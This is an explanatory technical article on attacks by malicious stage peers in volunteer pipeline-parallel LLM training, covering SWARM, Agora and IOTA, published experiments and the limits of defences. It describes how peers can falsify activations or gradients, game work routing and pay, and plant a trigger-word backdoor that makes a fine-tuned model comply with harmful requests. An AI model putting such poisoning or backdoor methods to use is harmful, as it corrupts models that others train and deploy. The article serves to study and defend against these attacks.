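# Malicious stage peers in pipeline-parallel training over the internet

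## How volunteers train one model in slices

Pipeline-parallel training over the internet lets people with ordinary graphics cards train a neural network that none of their machines could hold alone. A large language model is a sequence of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with numbers it stores, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Participants divide the sequence into groups of consecutive layers, called stages, and each participant's machine, called a stage peer, stores and computes one stage. Training text then passes through all the stages over home broadband and rented servers. A dishonest stage peer can corrupt everything that passes through its stage, and most known defences assume that every machine holds the complete model.

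Volunteers split the model into slices because training all of it takes more memory than one gaming card has. A good card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. At four bytes per weight, a model with 8.6 billion weights fills about 34 gigabytes. AdamW, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns derivatives into weight changes), stores two more numbers for every weight, which brings the total to roughly 100 gigabytes before the machine processes any text.

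### One batch through four stages

Take a model in four stages and a single passage of text. Stage 1 turns the passage's tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors, runs its layers and outputs an activation, which is one vector per token. Stage 2 takes that activation as its input and outputs another, and so on down the line. If hₛ is the activation that stage s outputs and θₛ stands for its weights, then every stage computes

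hₛ = fₛ(hₛ₋₁; θₛ).

Stage 4 predicts each next token and compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. The loss measures the size of the error.

Now the backward pass begins. Stage 4 computes how the loss depends on its own weights. This is its weight gradient, and it stays on the machine for the moment. Stage 4 also computes how the loss depends on h₃, the activation it received, and sends this activation gradient, g₃, back to stage 3. Stage 3 does the same by the chain rule, and then stage 2:

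weight gradient of stage s = (∂hₛ/∂θₛ)ᵀ gₛ

activation gradient for stage s−1: gₛ₋₁ = (∂hₛ/∂hₛ₋₁)ᵀ gₛ

Both lines contain gₛ, which came from the stage after, and both derivatives depend on hₛ₋₁, which came from the stage before. A peer in the middle has neither the text nor the loss. It adjusts its weights using numbers that other people's machines computed, and it cannot independently check whether they are right.

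One peer per stage would be slow and fragile, so several peers, called replicas, hold the same stage and process different passages at the same time. In the textbook scheme, replicas add up their weight gradients over many passages, average them with one another, and each apply the same update, so their weights remain identical. Real systems loosen this to save bandwidth. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Pluralis Research in which each replica updates its weights from its own gradients alone. Every 20 steps, the replicas of a stage average a rotating 5% of their weights, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. The replicas drift slightly apart between rounds, so the backward pass for a passage has to return to the same machine that ran the forward pass. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 0.4 higher by step 8,000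 when the backward pass could go to any replica.

Sending activations between stages is slow over a home connection. The activation for one 4,096-token passage in the team's 8.6-billion-parameter model is a table of 4,096 by 5,120 numbers, about 671 megabits, and a 200-megabit-per-second line needs more than three seconds to send it across one stage boundary. Two things make training workable despite this. First, computation grows faster than traffic as a model gets wider, because multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, while sending the result takes n² numbers. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) named this the square-cube law of distributed training in *SWARM Parallelism*. Second, the activations can be compressed. Avraham and colleagues build the layers so that everything they add to the activation lies in a small subspace that all stages share. A peer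 then sends about 51 coordinates per token instead of 5,120, and the receiver rebuilds the full activation exactly.

### Why robust aggregation stops at the stage boundary

In data parallelism, every peer holds all the weights. For example, ten peers might each compute a weight gradient on a different batch, then average the results. The gradients differ because the batches do, but each is a noisy estimate of the same vector, the direction in which the shared weights should move to lower the loss over the whole dataset.

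A plain average of these estimates offers no protection, because a dishonest peer can submit a vector a million times too large and move the mean anywhere. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, cites the general result that no linear way of combining gradients can withstand even one such peer. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with something a minority cannot move far, such as the median of each coordinate or an average that excludes outliers. The literature calls this Byzantine tolerance, where a Byzantine participant is one that may send anything. Long notes that attackers have still found ways to make models useless under aggregation rules that come with convergence proofs. Even so, the idea is sound wherever many peers estimate the same thing and most of them are honest.

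Between stages, by contrast, each activation has only one estimate, from the peer that computed it. Suppose three replicas of stage 2 are processing a recipe, a court ruling and a piece of Python code. Their activations should differ because the texts do. The median of the three represents none of the texts, so stage 3 can't use it to continue processing the recipe. A defender who wants a second estimate of the recipe's activation must have another machine run the same stage on the same passage.

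Activations from an honest stage have a typical size and spread across different batches, so a verifier can test whether new activations look typical. Passing this test doesn't show that they are correct, and a careful attacker can try to send incorrect activations that still pass.

Because the stages run in sequence, a false output is harder to contain than in data parallelism. There, a false gradient reaches the averaging step alongside the honest ones, and a filter can drop it before it affects anyone's weights. In a pipeline, by the time a loss is available, stage 3 has already computed on stage 2's false output, and stage 4 on stage 3's. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentinel* that the layers can amplify a small error until it crosses a detection threshold several stages later, so that an honest participant's machine comes under suspicion. Long writes that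 the data-parallel defences "do not generalize to sharded training", in which the model is split into pieces.

Robust aggregation still works among the replicas of a single pipeline stage. They hold the same or nearly the same weights, so their weight gradients estimate the same quantity, and a median or an outlier filter works on them as it does in data parallelism. This guards against a replica that sends a false weight gradient, but does little against one that reports an honest weight gradient and sends false activations downstream. Where the system routes passages to replicas at random, the false activations spread across all the replicas of the next stage. Each of these honestly computes a somewhat spoiled gradient, and none need stand out from the others. Robust aggregation also requires an honest majority within each stage, a condition that eight dishonest machines out of a hundred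 can break by making up half of a stage with sixteen replicas.

### Who does what in SWARM, protocol learning and IOTA

Most later systems descend from SWARM, a 2023 design by Ryabinin and colleagues. In addition to the stage peers, SWARM has trainer nodes, which hold no weights and need no graphics card. A trainer chooses a new route for each batch, picking a peer for each stage in turn. It finds available peers through a distributed hash table, a directory that the participating machines maintain jointly. It sends the batch to the peer with the smallest total processing time so far, so a machine twice as fast gets twice as many batches. If a peer fails to answer, the trainer gives the batch to another replica and bans the peer until it next announces itself in the directory, a matter of minutes.

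At regular intervals, SWARM's peers also compare the queues at each stage, and a peer from an underused stage moves to an overloaded one and downloads that stage's weights from the replicas already there. These mechanisms exist to keep training going through crashes and slow links. Long says the design assumes good actors, and Dolatabadi and colleagues note that its workers exchange activations and activation gradients without any verification. In the original test, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model with one billion shared parameters on cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any moment, not on volunteers' machines.

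Protocol learning is Long's name for a more ambitious arrangement, which is the research programme of Pluralis Research, where Long works. Participants contribute computing power and receive part-ownership of the model in return. That ownership would be worthless if anyone could take a working copy, so Long requires non-extractability, which means that no participant or group can assemble the full weights for less than it would cost to train the model from scratch. Part-ownership gives people a reason to fake work, and non-extractability makes the work harder to check, because a checker that stored every stage would hold the full weights, which the scheme forbids.

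Agora, Pluralis Research's working system, kept SWARM's division between workers (the stage peers) and trainers in its 2026 form. Every activation went through a trainer. The trainer stored the input it sent to each stage and, in the backward pass, sent it again with the activation gradient. The worker then recomputed its forward pass and calculated the derivatives. Pluralis added an admission server, the Authorizer, which tested a newcomer's hardware and connection, checked that it ran an unmodified copy of the software, assigned it to whichever stage was short of machines and issued a short-lived signed credential. Peers refused connections from anyone without this credential. Volunteers could serve only the middle stages. The company ran the first stage, which received the text, the last stage, which computed the loss, and all the machines that averaged among replicas. Those machines took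 a plain mean, weighted by how many samples each replica had processed, and did not use robust aggregation, although this was the only place in the pipeline where it would have fitted.

The design has since changed. According to Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture*, the current version has no separate trainers. Workers in the first stage draw the text themselves, and each worker chooses a machine in the next stage and sends its activation there directly. Peers find one another through records in a central Metadata Store. Activations no longer have to pass through a trainer between stages, but this also removes a convenient place to check them. Dolatabadi and colleagues put their verifiers on the trainer nodes, which all the traffic used to pass through.

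IOTA, from the company Macrocosmos AI, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design. The hub, called the orchestrator, assigns each newly registered miner a layer to train and monitors everyone's progress. Miners are the stage peers, and they pass activations along by uploading them to storage that the other parties can read. Once a set fraction of miners have each finished a minimum number of batches, the orchestrator signals them to merge their weights with those of the other miners on the same layer. A new miner waits for the next full synchronization, copies the weights and optimizer state, and starts work. Validators rerun parts of a randomly chosen miner's work and score it, and the score determines the miner's pay.

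In IOTA, strangers run both ends of the pipeline, which the 2026 Agora run reserved for the operator. First-layer miners read and tokenize the data, and last-layer miners compute the loss. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume honest workers at both ends, and a defence that relies on this assumption would need extra protection in a network like IOTA.

### The public runs of 2025 and 2026

Pluralis Research ran the largest documented volunteer training runs with a sliced model. Its *What is Agora?* lists three such runs. *node0*, the code page of the first run, and the Agora paper describe who could join.

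| Run | Date | Training text | Machines | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion tokens | not stated | the public, with a consumer card of 16 GB or more |
| Pluralis-8B (8.6 billion parameters) | May–June 2026 | 500 billion tokens | 330 volunteer nodes in all, about 60 at a time, plus 44 run by the company | owners of approved cards who passed admission; middle stages only |
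| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion tokens | not stated | not stated |

The 13B model is the biggest, but its run was a short systems test of the new architecture. Pluralis-8B shows a full-length training run surviving on volunteers' machines. The paper puts its training at about 500 billion tokens, which matches 60,000 steps of 8.4 million tokens each, while the company's list gives 531.8 billion. The model had seven stages, and the five that volunteers could join held 20 of its 32 transformer blocks. Over 40 days, Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The final loss was 2.41. The team also tracked a reference run on a dedicated cluster for the first 27,000 steps, and the volunteer run's loss was slightly higher. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

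Whether the run was permissionless depends on how strictly the word is defined. The paper uses the term, and the organisers did not know many of the 176 people and organisations that took part. But joining required at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit connection, a latency of no more than 80 milliseconds, and a free place. Only 208 of the 612 clients that tried to join ever got in, mostly because the run was full. One company's server decided each admission and could end a membership by declining to renew the credential. The paper concedes that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Open enrolment with admission controlled by one company is a fairer description. Node0 was advertised as open to anyone with a suitable card, which is a lower hardware requirement. IOTA lets miners register at any time, which is closer to permissionless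 in the strict sense, but Quinque and colleagues present preliminary results ahead of a production release, not a finished run.

The Authorizer, which checks who joins and what software they run, was most of the defence Pluralis-8B had. A typical middle stage had four company machines and twelve volunteer machines, so eight colluding volunteer machines would have been enough to end the honest majority there. Fewer than eight people could have controlled them, since the run allowed one party to bring several machines and its 176 operators had 330 nodes, nearly two each. Peers could also pass the Authorizer's checks and then send false numbers. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of Agora, an undated page, lists defence against peers who set out to disrupt training as future work, "not yet implemented".

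## What a dishonest stage peer can change

That defence starts with a threat model, a written statement of who might attack the network, what they can change, what they know and what they want. For the 2026 Agora run, the threat model might describe one person who controls up to five of the sixteen replicas in a middle stage, has altered the software since passing the Authorizer's check, knows how the defence works, and wants credit for training without doing the computation.

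Each of these details affects the choice of defence. If the operator picks two of the sixteen replicas at random, gives them the same passage and compares the results, this person will control both machines one time in twelve and can pass the check by returning the same false result from each. If the person wants to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, their machines will do all the work assigned to them, so a defence built to catch idle machines won't detect them.

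### What a peer controls

A stage peer can falsify the activations it sends forward and the activation gradients it sends back. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested one attack of each kind, with a single dishonest stage in the pipeline. The forward attack flips the sign of every number in the activation, and the backward attack replaces the activation gradient with random noise. The next honest machine can only continue computing with whatever it receives, even a table of zeros.

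The peer can also change its own weights and then compute honestly with them. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) describes a peer that does this while a group fine-tunes a public model. Beforehand, the attacker trains a copy of the model, changing only the layers in their own stage, until a trigger word makes the model comply with harmful requests. The attacker then subtracts the original weights from the trained ones and adds the difference to the stage in small portions during the real run. This barely changes the loss on ordinary text. A verifier who copied the peer's weights and reran its work would get the same results, so catching the change requires knowing what the weights should be.

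The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. First, each stage had only one peer, so no honest replicas diluted the change. If a stage has sixteen replicas and combines them with a plain average, a change to one replica shrinks to a sixteenth of its size and spreads to the other fifteen, although the attacker can add it again after every round. Second, the attacker could prepare on the finished base model, which does not exist yet in a run that starts from random weights.

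A dishonest peer can also interfere when replicas average their gradients. In Butterfly All-Reduce, a common way to average without a central server, each replica cuts its weight gradient into as many slices as there are replicas. Each peer is assigned one slice, collects it from every replica and sends back the average. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) points out that a dishonest peer can therefore submit a false gradient of its own or return a false average for its slice. With sixteen replicas, the false average gives it control over a sixteenth of the stage's update. A robust aggregation rule does not help if the dishonest peer applies it, so the paper adds a separate test of each average. It also counts false accusations against honest peers and refusals to send data on time as attacks. Volunteers in the 2026 Agora run could not return false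 averages because the company's machines did the averaging, but IOTA's miners average slices for one another.

Finally, a peer can influence how much work it gets. SWARM's trainers time each peer's replies and send more batches to faster peers, so a peer can attract more work by skipping the computation. If one of four replicas replies four times as fast as each of the others, it receives four of every seven batches, or 57% of the stage's traffic. Network delay still limits how fast the dishonest peer can reply, but the speed of its graphics card no longer does.

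SWARM's peers also report their own queue lengths, which determine which peers move to another stage. The pseudocode from Ryabinin and colleagues doesn't check these reports, and it first moves the least busy peer in the least busy stage. A dishonest peer in stage 3 could claim a very long queue to draw other peers there. If an accomplice in the least busy stage claims an empty queue, it is likely to be the next to move, and repeating this gathers dishonest peers in one stage. A dishonest peer can also send false weights to new peers that copy from it.

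### What the attacker wants and where the peer sits

In what Lu and colleagues call an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to disrupt training and can introduce large, crude errors, as long as they do their damage before anyone removes the peer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to learn a hidden behaviour and needs the rest of training to go well, because nobody will deploy a broken model. Watching the loss can reveal disruption but is a poor way to look for a hidden behaviour.

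A participant who wants pay without work has no quarrel with the model at all. This person sends whatever is cheapest to produce and likely to pass, and the damage is a side effect. IOTA creates the temptation by paying for each backward pass a miner processes, so a miner that fakes passes quickly would earn more than an honest one. Quinque and colleagues try to limit this by not telling miners when a validator is following them. (A peer can also quietly copy the weights or try to reconstruct private training text, but neither alters the training.)

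The peer's options for pursuing any of these aims depend on its stage. A first-stage peer reads the text, so it can replace it. Every later machine then computes correctly on the wrong passage, so no check on those machines will show a fault.

A last-stage peer compares the predictions with the real next tokens. A dishonest one can use the wrong tokens, and it can report any loss it likes, so an operator can't trust the loss curve. The last stage also produces the first activation gradient, from which every earlier stage derives its own. Because the backward formulas only multiply that gradient by derivatives, doubling it makes the passage count twice in every earlier stage's update, and reversing its sign trains those stages to predict the passage worse.

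A middle-stage peer sees neither the text nor the loss. Ersoy and colleagues chose this position for their attack because it is more constrained, which makes a successful attack more worrying. The peer still receives an activation gradient for every passage, which shows how to change its output to raise the loss fastest. The gradient arrives too late to use on that passage, but it can help the peer decide how to change its output for later ones.

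### Seven ways to falsify a message

*Sentinel* (Dolatabadi et al., March 2026) defines seven types of tampering, each of which applies to both activations and activation gradients. In the table, x is the list of numbers an honest peer would send.

| Type | What the peer sends | How much work it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same list every time, such as all zeros | almost none |
| Random | new draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | almost none |
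| Scaled | x times a fixed factor; a factor of −1 reverses it | all the honest work |
| Sign-flipped | x, with each number's sign reversed with some probability | all the honest work |
| Noisy | x plus random noise | all the honest work |
| Delayed | the list from a number of steps earlier | all the honest work, or almost none if the peer keeps replaying an old list |
| Statistically disguised | random numbers based on the mean and spread of x | an estimate of that mean and spread |

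The last column helps distinguish participants' aims. A participant who wants pay without work will probably send constants, random numbers or replayed lists, because scaling or flipping a result requires computing it in full first. The other changes make sense only for someone who wants to do damage.

The disguised type, which the paper calls invisible noise, is easier to detect than its name suggests. The peer sends μ + zσε, where μ and σ are the honest mean and standard deviation, ε is a random draw with standard deviation 1, and z comes from a chosen quantile of the normal distribution. Since z is 1.28 at the 90% setting and 2.33 at the 99% setting, the false numbers are spread more widely than the honest ones by those factors, and a simple test of spread could detect the difference. An attacker who set z to 1 would be harder to detect.

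None of the seven attacks steers the model towards a chosen behaviour. They are a reasonable test set for disruption and for some kinds of idleness. Catching all seven is no evidence that a defence can detect altered weights, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats they do not address.

### How far an error travels

If stage 2 of the four-stage model sends h₂ + δ instead of h₂, stages 3 and 4 compute on a false activation, and the loss is wrong. The activation gradients g₃, g₂ and g₁ sent back through the pipeline are then wrong too. As a result, all four stages compute a false weight gradient for this passage, including stage 1, which had finished its forward pass before the tampering.

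If stage 2 sends an honest activation and falsifies only g₁, the error reaches stage 1 and stops. A peer in stage 3 that falsified g₂ would affect stages 1 and 2. The loss for the passage has already been computed by then, so it does not show the error. Later stages are affected only in subsequent batches, after the earlier stages have updated their weights in the wrong direction and begun to output different activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, which leaves more room for a large change to an activation.

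How much an error grows depends on the sensitivity of the stages it passes through. A stage's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. If two activations differ by 0.1 and the stage has L = 2, its two outputs differ by at most 0.2. The constants of successive stages multiply, so for an error δ that starts in the output of stage s of a p-stage model,

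size of the error in the final output ≤ Lₛ₊₁ × Lₛ₊₂ × … × Lₚ × size of δ.

With L₃ = 2 and L₄ = 3, an error of 0.1 from stage 2 can reach 0.6. In a seven-stage model where every constant is 2, the same error from stage 2 passes through five more stages and can reach 3.2, while from stage 6 it can reach only 0.2. An attacker at an early stage can therefore cause a larger final error when the constants are above 1. If every constant were 0.9, the error from stage 2 would shrink to at most 0.06.

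Dolatabadi and colleagues extend this product to the damage done to the weights of the dishonest peer's own stage:

change in the averaged weight gradient of stage s ≤ (1/d) × Kₛ × Lₛ₊₁ × … × Lₚ × size of δ.

Here d is the number of replicas, and Kₛ measures how strongly the stage's output depends on its own weights. With K₂ = 1.5, the same L₃ and L₄, and sixteen replicas, one peer's error of 0.1 changes the average by at most 0.056. Four such peers can change it by 0.225.

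Both formulas describe a worst case and may be far too pessimistic. The constant L covers the most sensitive direction of the most sensitive input, and an error would have to hit that direction at every stage to grow as much as the product allows. For example, a stage that doubles one of 5,120 directions and halves all the others has a constant of 2, but it shrinks a random error to about half its original size. The formulas therefore probably overstate the effect of random noise more than that of an attacker who uses the returning activation gradients to find the sensitive directions.

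The second formula can also underestimate the change in the gradient. Its derivation assumes that the error is small and that the later stages' derivatives multiply it only once. In general they multiply it twice, first as the error passes forward to the loss and again as the resulting change in the gradient passes back. Suppose stage 3 multiplies its input by 2, stage 4 multiplies by 3, and the loss is half the square of the output. The activation gradient g₂ is 36 when h₂ is 1 and 39.6 when h₂ is 1.1. The change is 3.6, whereas multiplying the error of 0.1 once by 2 and 3 gives 0.6.

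The factor 1/d is another weak point, because it assumes that every replica handles an equal share of the passages. The fast cheat described above had 57% of its stage's traffic, but the formula would assign it 25%. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe their bounds as a way to connect detection with training, and do not claim they are tight. The bounds help show that early stages, sensitive stages and stages with few replicas deserve the most protection, but they are a poor basis for calculating how much tampering a network can tolerate.

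### Which assumptions hold

The four studies begin from quite different attackers.

| Study | Dishonest peers | Cooperation among them | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | one middle stage, with knowledge of most training details | none | first and last stages |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | under half the replicas of each middle stage | none at first; later, attacks at the same time | first and last stages, and the verifiers |
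| Ersoy and colleagues | one middle stage, with a copy of the base model | none needed | first and last stages are outside the study |
| Gorbunov and colleagues | under half of all peers, in data-parallel training | full | no particular peer |

Lu and colleagues trust the first and last stages because the organiser owns the data and the labels. This is reasonable if the organiser runs those stages, as it did in the 2026 Agora run but does not in IOTA.

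The *Sentinel* defence also relies on honest trainer nodes, because its verifiers run on them. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe trainers as cheap machines that the network's coordinator controls. In the original SWARM design, however, each worker runs its own trainer process, so a dishonest participant would be operating a verifier. For networks that give the trainer role to volunteers, Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest authentication and leave the details to future work. Authentication establishes who runs a machine, but not whether the machine reports honestly.

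The assumption that attackers don't cooperate is the hardest to justify. The Agora run allowed one person to have several machines, and that person could easily coordinate them. Dolatabadi and colleagues relax the assumption, but in their tests dishonest peers collude only by attacking during the same steps. Their method coped until about 60% of the attackers did so, after which it flagged many more honest peers. Peers in neighbouring stages could cooperate more cleverly, with one vouching for the other's false activation. Gorbunov and colleagues make the safer assumption that attackers cooperate fully and know everything except the honest peers' private keys and the internals of the random draw that decides whom to check.

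Some networks cannot have an honest majority in every stage. Lu and colleagues note that most organisers can afford only one pipeline, so each stage has one peer and no majority is possible. Where stages have replicas, the proportion of honest peers changes as peers join and leave. Gorbunov and colleagues assume a fixed set of dishonest peers in their analysis, but about 17 peers joined the Agora run each day.

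In the example of the fast cheat, the honest-majority condition holds because three of the four machines are honest, but the dishonest one produces most of the activations leaving that stage. A defence that takes the typical activation as its standard of honesty would then base that standard mainly on the attacker's output. The threat model should therefore require an honest majority of traffic as well as of machines, or the network should cap the share of batches that any one peer can receive.

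## How much damage tampering has done in experiments

Three studies have let dishonest stage peers tamper with training that had no defences. In two, the attackers tried to wreck the model. In the third, one attacker planted a hidden behaviour and left the rest of the model alone.

The two studies of wrecking report the damage as loss or as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 40 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity. A model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.

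### Fine-tuning on six machines

In 2024, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models, which means they trained them further on new text. They split each model across six machines, with no replicas, and one middle stage sent either reversed activations or random activation gradients. The attack rate, 0.3 or 0.7, set how often it did so. The table shows the final perplexities.

| Model and text | No attack | Activations, 0.3 | Activations, 0.7 | Activation gradients, 0.3 | Activation gradients, 0.7 |
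|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, encyclopedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, scientific abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, encyclopedia | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, scientific abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

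At a rate of 0.7, ten of the twelve attacked runs ended with more than ten times the clean perplexity, and the worst reached 87 times. Lu and colleagues mention increases above 200 times, but their main results contain none that large. At least part of the harm was in the weights, since the training loss in the undefended runs stayed high even in iterations without tampering.

Neither kind of tampering was always worse. At 0.7, noise in the activation gradients hurt OPT-350M at least as much as reversed activations did on all three kinds of text, but reversed activations hurt GPT-2 more on all three. In further runs, reversed activations also damaged Bloom-7B, the largest model in any of the three studies, raising its perplexity from 59 to 818 on scientific abstracts and from 103 to 3,077 on web pages.

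At 0.3, the attacked model even finished with a lower perplexity than the clean one in seven of the twelve runs. Lu and colleagues suggest that the clean models had overfitted, having trained for so long that they were memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Occasional tampering might have slowed the memorising. This explanation is plausible, because runs with their own defence also had lower perplexity than the clean runs, in one case a third as high.

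If that is right, the clean column is a poor baseline. GPT-2 on scientific abstracts reached a perplexity of 19.1 in the defended run, so it could do better than the 35.3 it reached in the clean run. With noisy activation gradients at a rate of 0.3, it ended at 23.4, which is a third lower than the clean figure but 22% higher than the defended one. Comparison with the clean runs probably understates the severe results too. Reversed activations at 0.7 raised this model's perplexity to 24 times the clean figure and 44 times the defended one.

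A fairer baseline would be the clean run at its best point, before it began to overfit. It would also help to know each model's perplexity before fine-tuning, which the main results leave out. The experiment shows that frequent tampering at one stage can ruin a fine-tuning run, but it can't show that a tampering rate of 0.3 is harmless. At that rate, reversed activations still raised GPT-2's perplexity on web pages from 53 to 989.

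### Pretraining with a quarter of the peers dishonest

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained from random weights on web collections much larger than their runs could use, so overfitting is not a concern. Their main model was a Llama 3 design with 0.6 billion parameters and 16 layers. Each layer was a stage with eight replicas, for 128 stage peers in all. They simulated these peers on a few data-centre servers, so the results include none of the delays and dropouts of home connections.

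The peers running the first layer and the last two were always honest. In each of the remaining stages, two of the eight replicas were malicious. All peers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, and then the malicious ones began attacking in groups of six.

Each passage goes through 13 stages that may contain an attacker. If a quarter of the peers in these stages are attackers, spread at random, a passage's chance of avoiding them all is 0.75¹³, or about 2%. Once every attacker has started tampering, nearly all the training text therefore passes through at least one of them. In data parallelism, a dishonest quarter of the peers would handle only about a quarter of the text.

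The table gives the final validation losses on C4, a collection of web pages, with the perplexity in brackets. Without any attack, the loss was 3.82 and the perplexity 46.

| What the attackers sent | In place of activations | In place of activation gradients |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 (128,000) | 3.94 (52) |
| All ones | 7.78 (2,390) | 10.63 (41,400) |
| Random numbers | 7.78 (2,390) | 9.60 (14,700) |
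| The honest numbers with every sign reversed | 4.11 (61) | 3.89 (49) |
| The honest numbers with 1% of signs flipped | 4.67 (107) | 3.98 (54) |
| The honest numbers plus noise | 3.89 (49) | 10.81 (49,700) |
| Numbers from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 (2,150) | 10.16 (25,800) |
| Statistically disguised noise (99% setting) | 7.68 (2,170) | 4.18 (65) |

The pattern was similar on two other text collections. Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated two of their defended runs with five random seeds but report no repeats of the undefended ones, so small differences between rows may be noise. Attack-free runs on the same text with and without the defence differed by up to 0.02, which gives a rough idea of the size of that noise.

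Zeroing the activations gave a loss of 11.76 on all three text collections, almost exactly what a model would get by giving all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability. In this kind of network, zeroed activations stay zero through every later layer, so the last stage receives no information about the text.

It is unclear from the description of the evaluation whether the dishonest peers were still sending zeros while the researchers computed the validation loss. If they were, the loss would be 11.76 however good the weights were, and some of the damage in the activations column might disappear as soon as the attackers left. The activation-gradient column does not have this problem, because computing a validation loss involves no backward pass. The loss of 10.16 for delayed activation gradients reflects damage to the weights, which removing every attacker would not undo.

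Four of the activation attacks in the table ended with a loss near 7.7, which is probably the loss of a model that has learned little more than how common each token is. The honest last stage can learn these frequencies from the loss even when the activations it receives are useless.

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran only one experiment without a defence on separate machines. They used SWARM to train the same model on 128 rented cloud computers, and three of the eight peers in each middle stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. Training broke down in this experiment too, but they stopped it after 2,500 steps and show the result only as a curve.

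### When activations matter more, and when activation gradients do

Activations and activation gradients differ in how far an error spreads and in how large the values from honest peers are, and both differences help explain the table. Sending zeros shows how much the spread matters. A later stage that receives zeros instead of an activation loses all information about the passage. An earlier stage that receives zeros instead of an activation gradient learns nothing from that passage, which is like training on a smaller batch, and the loss rises only from 3.82 to 3.94.

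Tampering with activation gradients can also do more damage because they are smaller than activations. Noise that is slight compared with an activation can swamp an activation gradient, which probably explains why adding noise gave 3.89 for activations and 10.81 for activation gradients. All ones and random numbers are also far larger than honest activation gradients. AdamW limits how far a single step can move the weights, but a false gradient many times larger than the honest ones still determines the direction of that step.

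The statistically disguised noise, whose values were about the right size, did as much damage as plain random numbers when it replaced activations, because it gave the next stage no information about the passage. It did much less harm when it replaced activation gradients. Random errors of moderate size point in a different direction each time, so they largely cancel over many passages.

Delayed activation gradients are harder to explain. They were correct when first computed, so their size should be about right, yet they took the loss to 10.16. A likely reason is that their errors don't cancel. Old activation gradients keep pushing the weights to correct mistakes the model made 100 steps ago, so the correction goes too far. Dolatabadi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

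Reversed signs raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity only from 46 to 61, although reversed activations had ruined most of the fine-tuning runs at a rate of 0.7. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. In the fine-tuning runs, all the text went through a single malicious machine, and the models had already learned to rely on activations of the usual sign. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was still early in training when the attacks began, and it may have learned to work with both signs. Because the same attack can do little damage to one network and ruin another, an operator should not rule out a threat because it failed in somebody else's test.

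The small increases in the table matter too. Disguised noise in activation gradients raised the perplexity by 43%, from 46 to 65, though Dolatabadi and colleagues describe its impact as minimal. Another way to judge a small increase is by how much training it wastes. A clean run of 30,000 steps on the same text ended at a loss of 3.35, which is 0.47 lower than a clean run of 5,000 steps. If the loss falls by the same amount with each doubling of the number of steps, an attacked run that ends at 3.98 after 5,000 steps has got about as far as a clean run would in 2,700. This estimate is crude and probably overstates the waste, since loss falls faster early in training, but it suggests that flipping 1% of the signs in the activation gradients could waste a good part of everyone's work without the run looking broken.

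### A hidden behaviour planted from one stage

The attack that Ersoy and colleagues tested in April 2026 hardly changes the loss, so the loss can't be used to measure the damage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small public chat model, on conversations about finance for 750 steps. They split the model's 16 layers into four stages, and the attacker controlled the second. They then sent the model harmful requests and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether each answer was safe.

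After fine-tuning without an attack, the model gave safe answers 80% of the time. After the attack, it gave safe answers to only 6% of requests containing the attacker's trigger word. According to *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary by Gensyn, where two of the researchers work, the attacked model behaved much like an unattacked one when the trigger was absent.

Ordinary fine-tuning had thus already made 20% of the answers unsafe. The attack added 74 percentage points, which is still a very large effect for an attacker confined to one middle stage.

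The researchers then gave the model further training on safe answers to harmful requests. The trigger still worked on more than 60% of harmful prompts. The researchers tried several versions of the attack and report mainly on the one that worked best, so a defender can't use this figure to estimate how often an attacker would succeed. An abrupt version caused a visible spike in the validation loss, and the safety training removed its effect.

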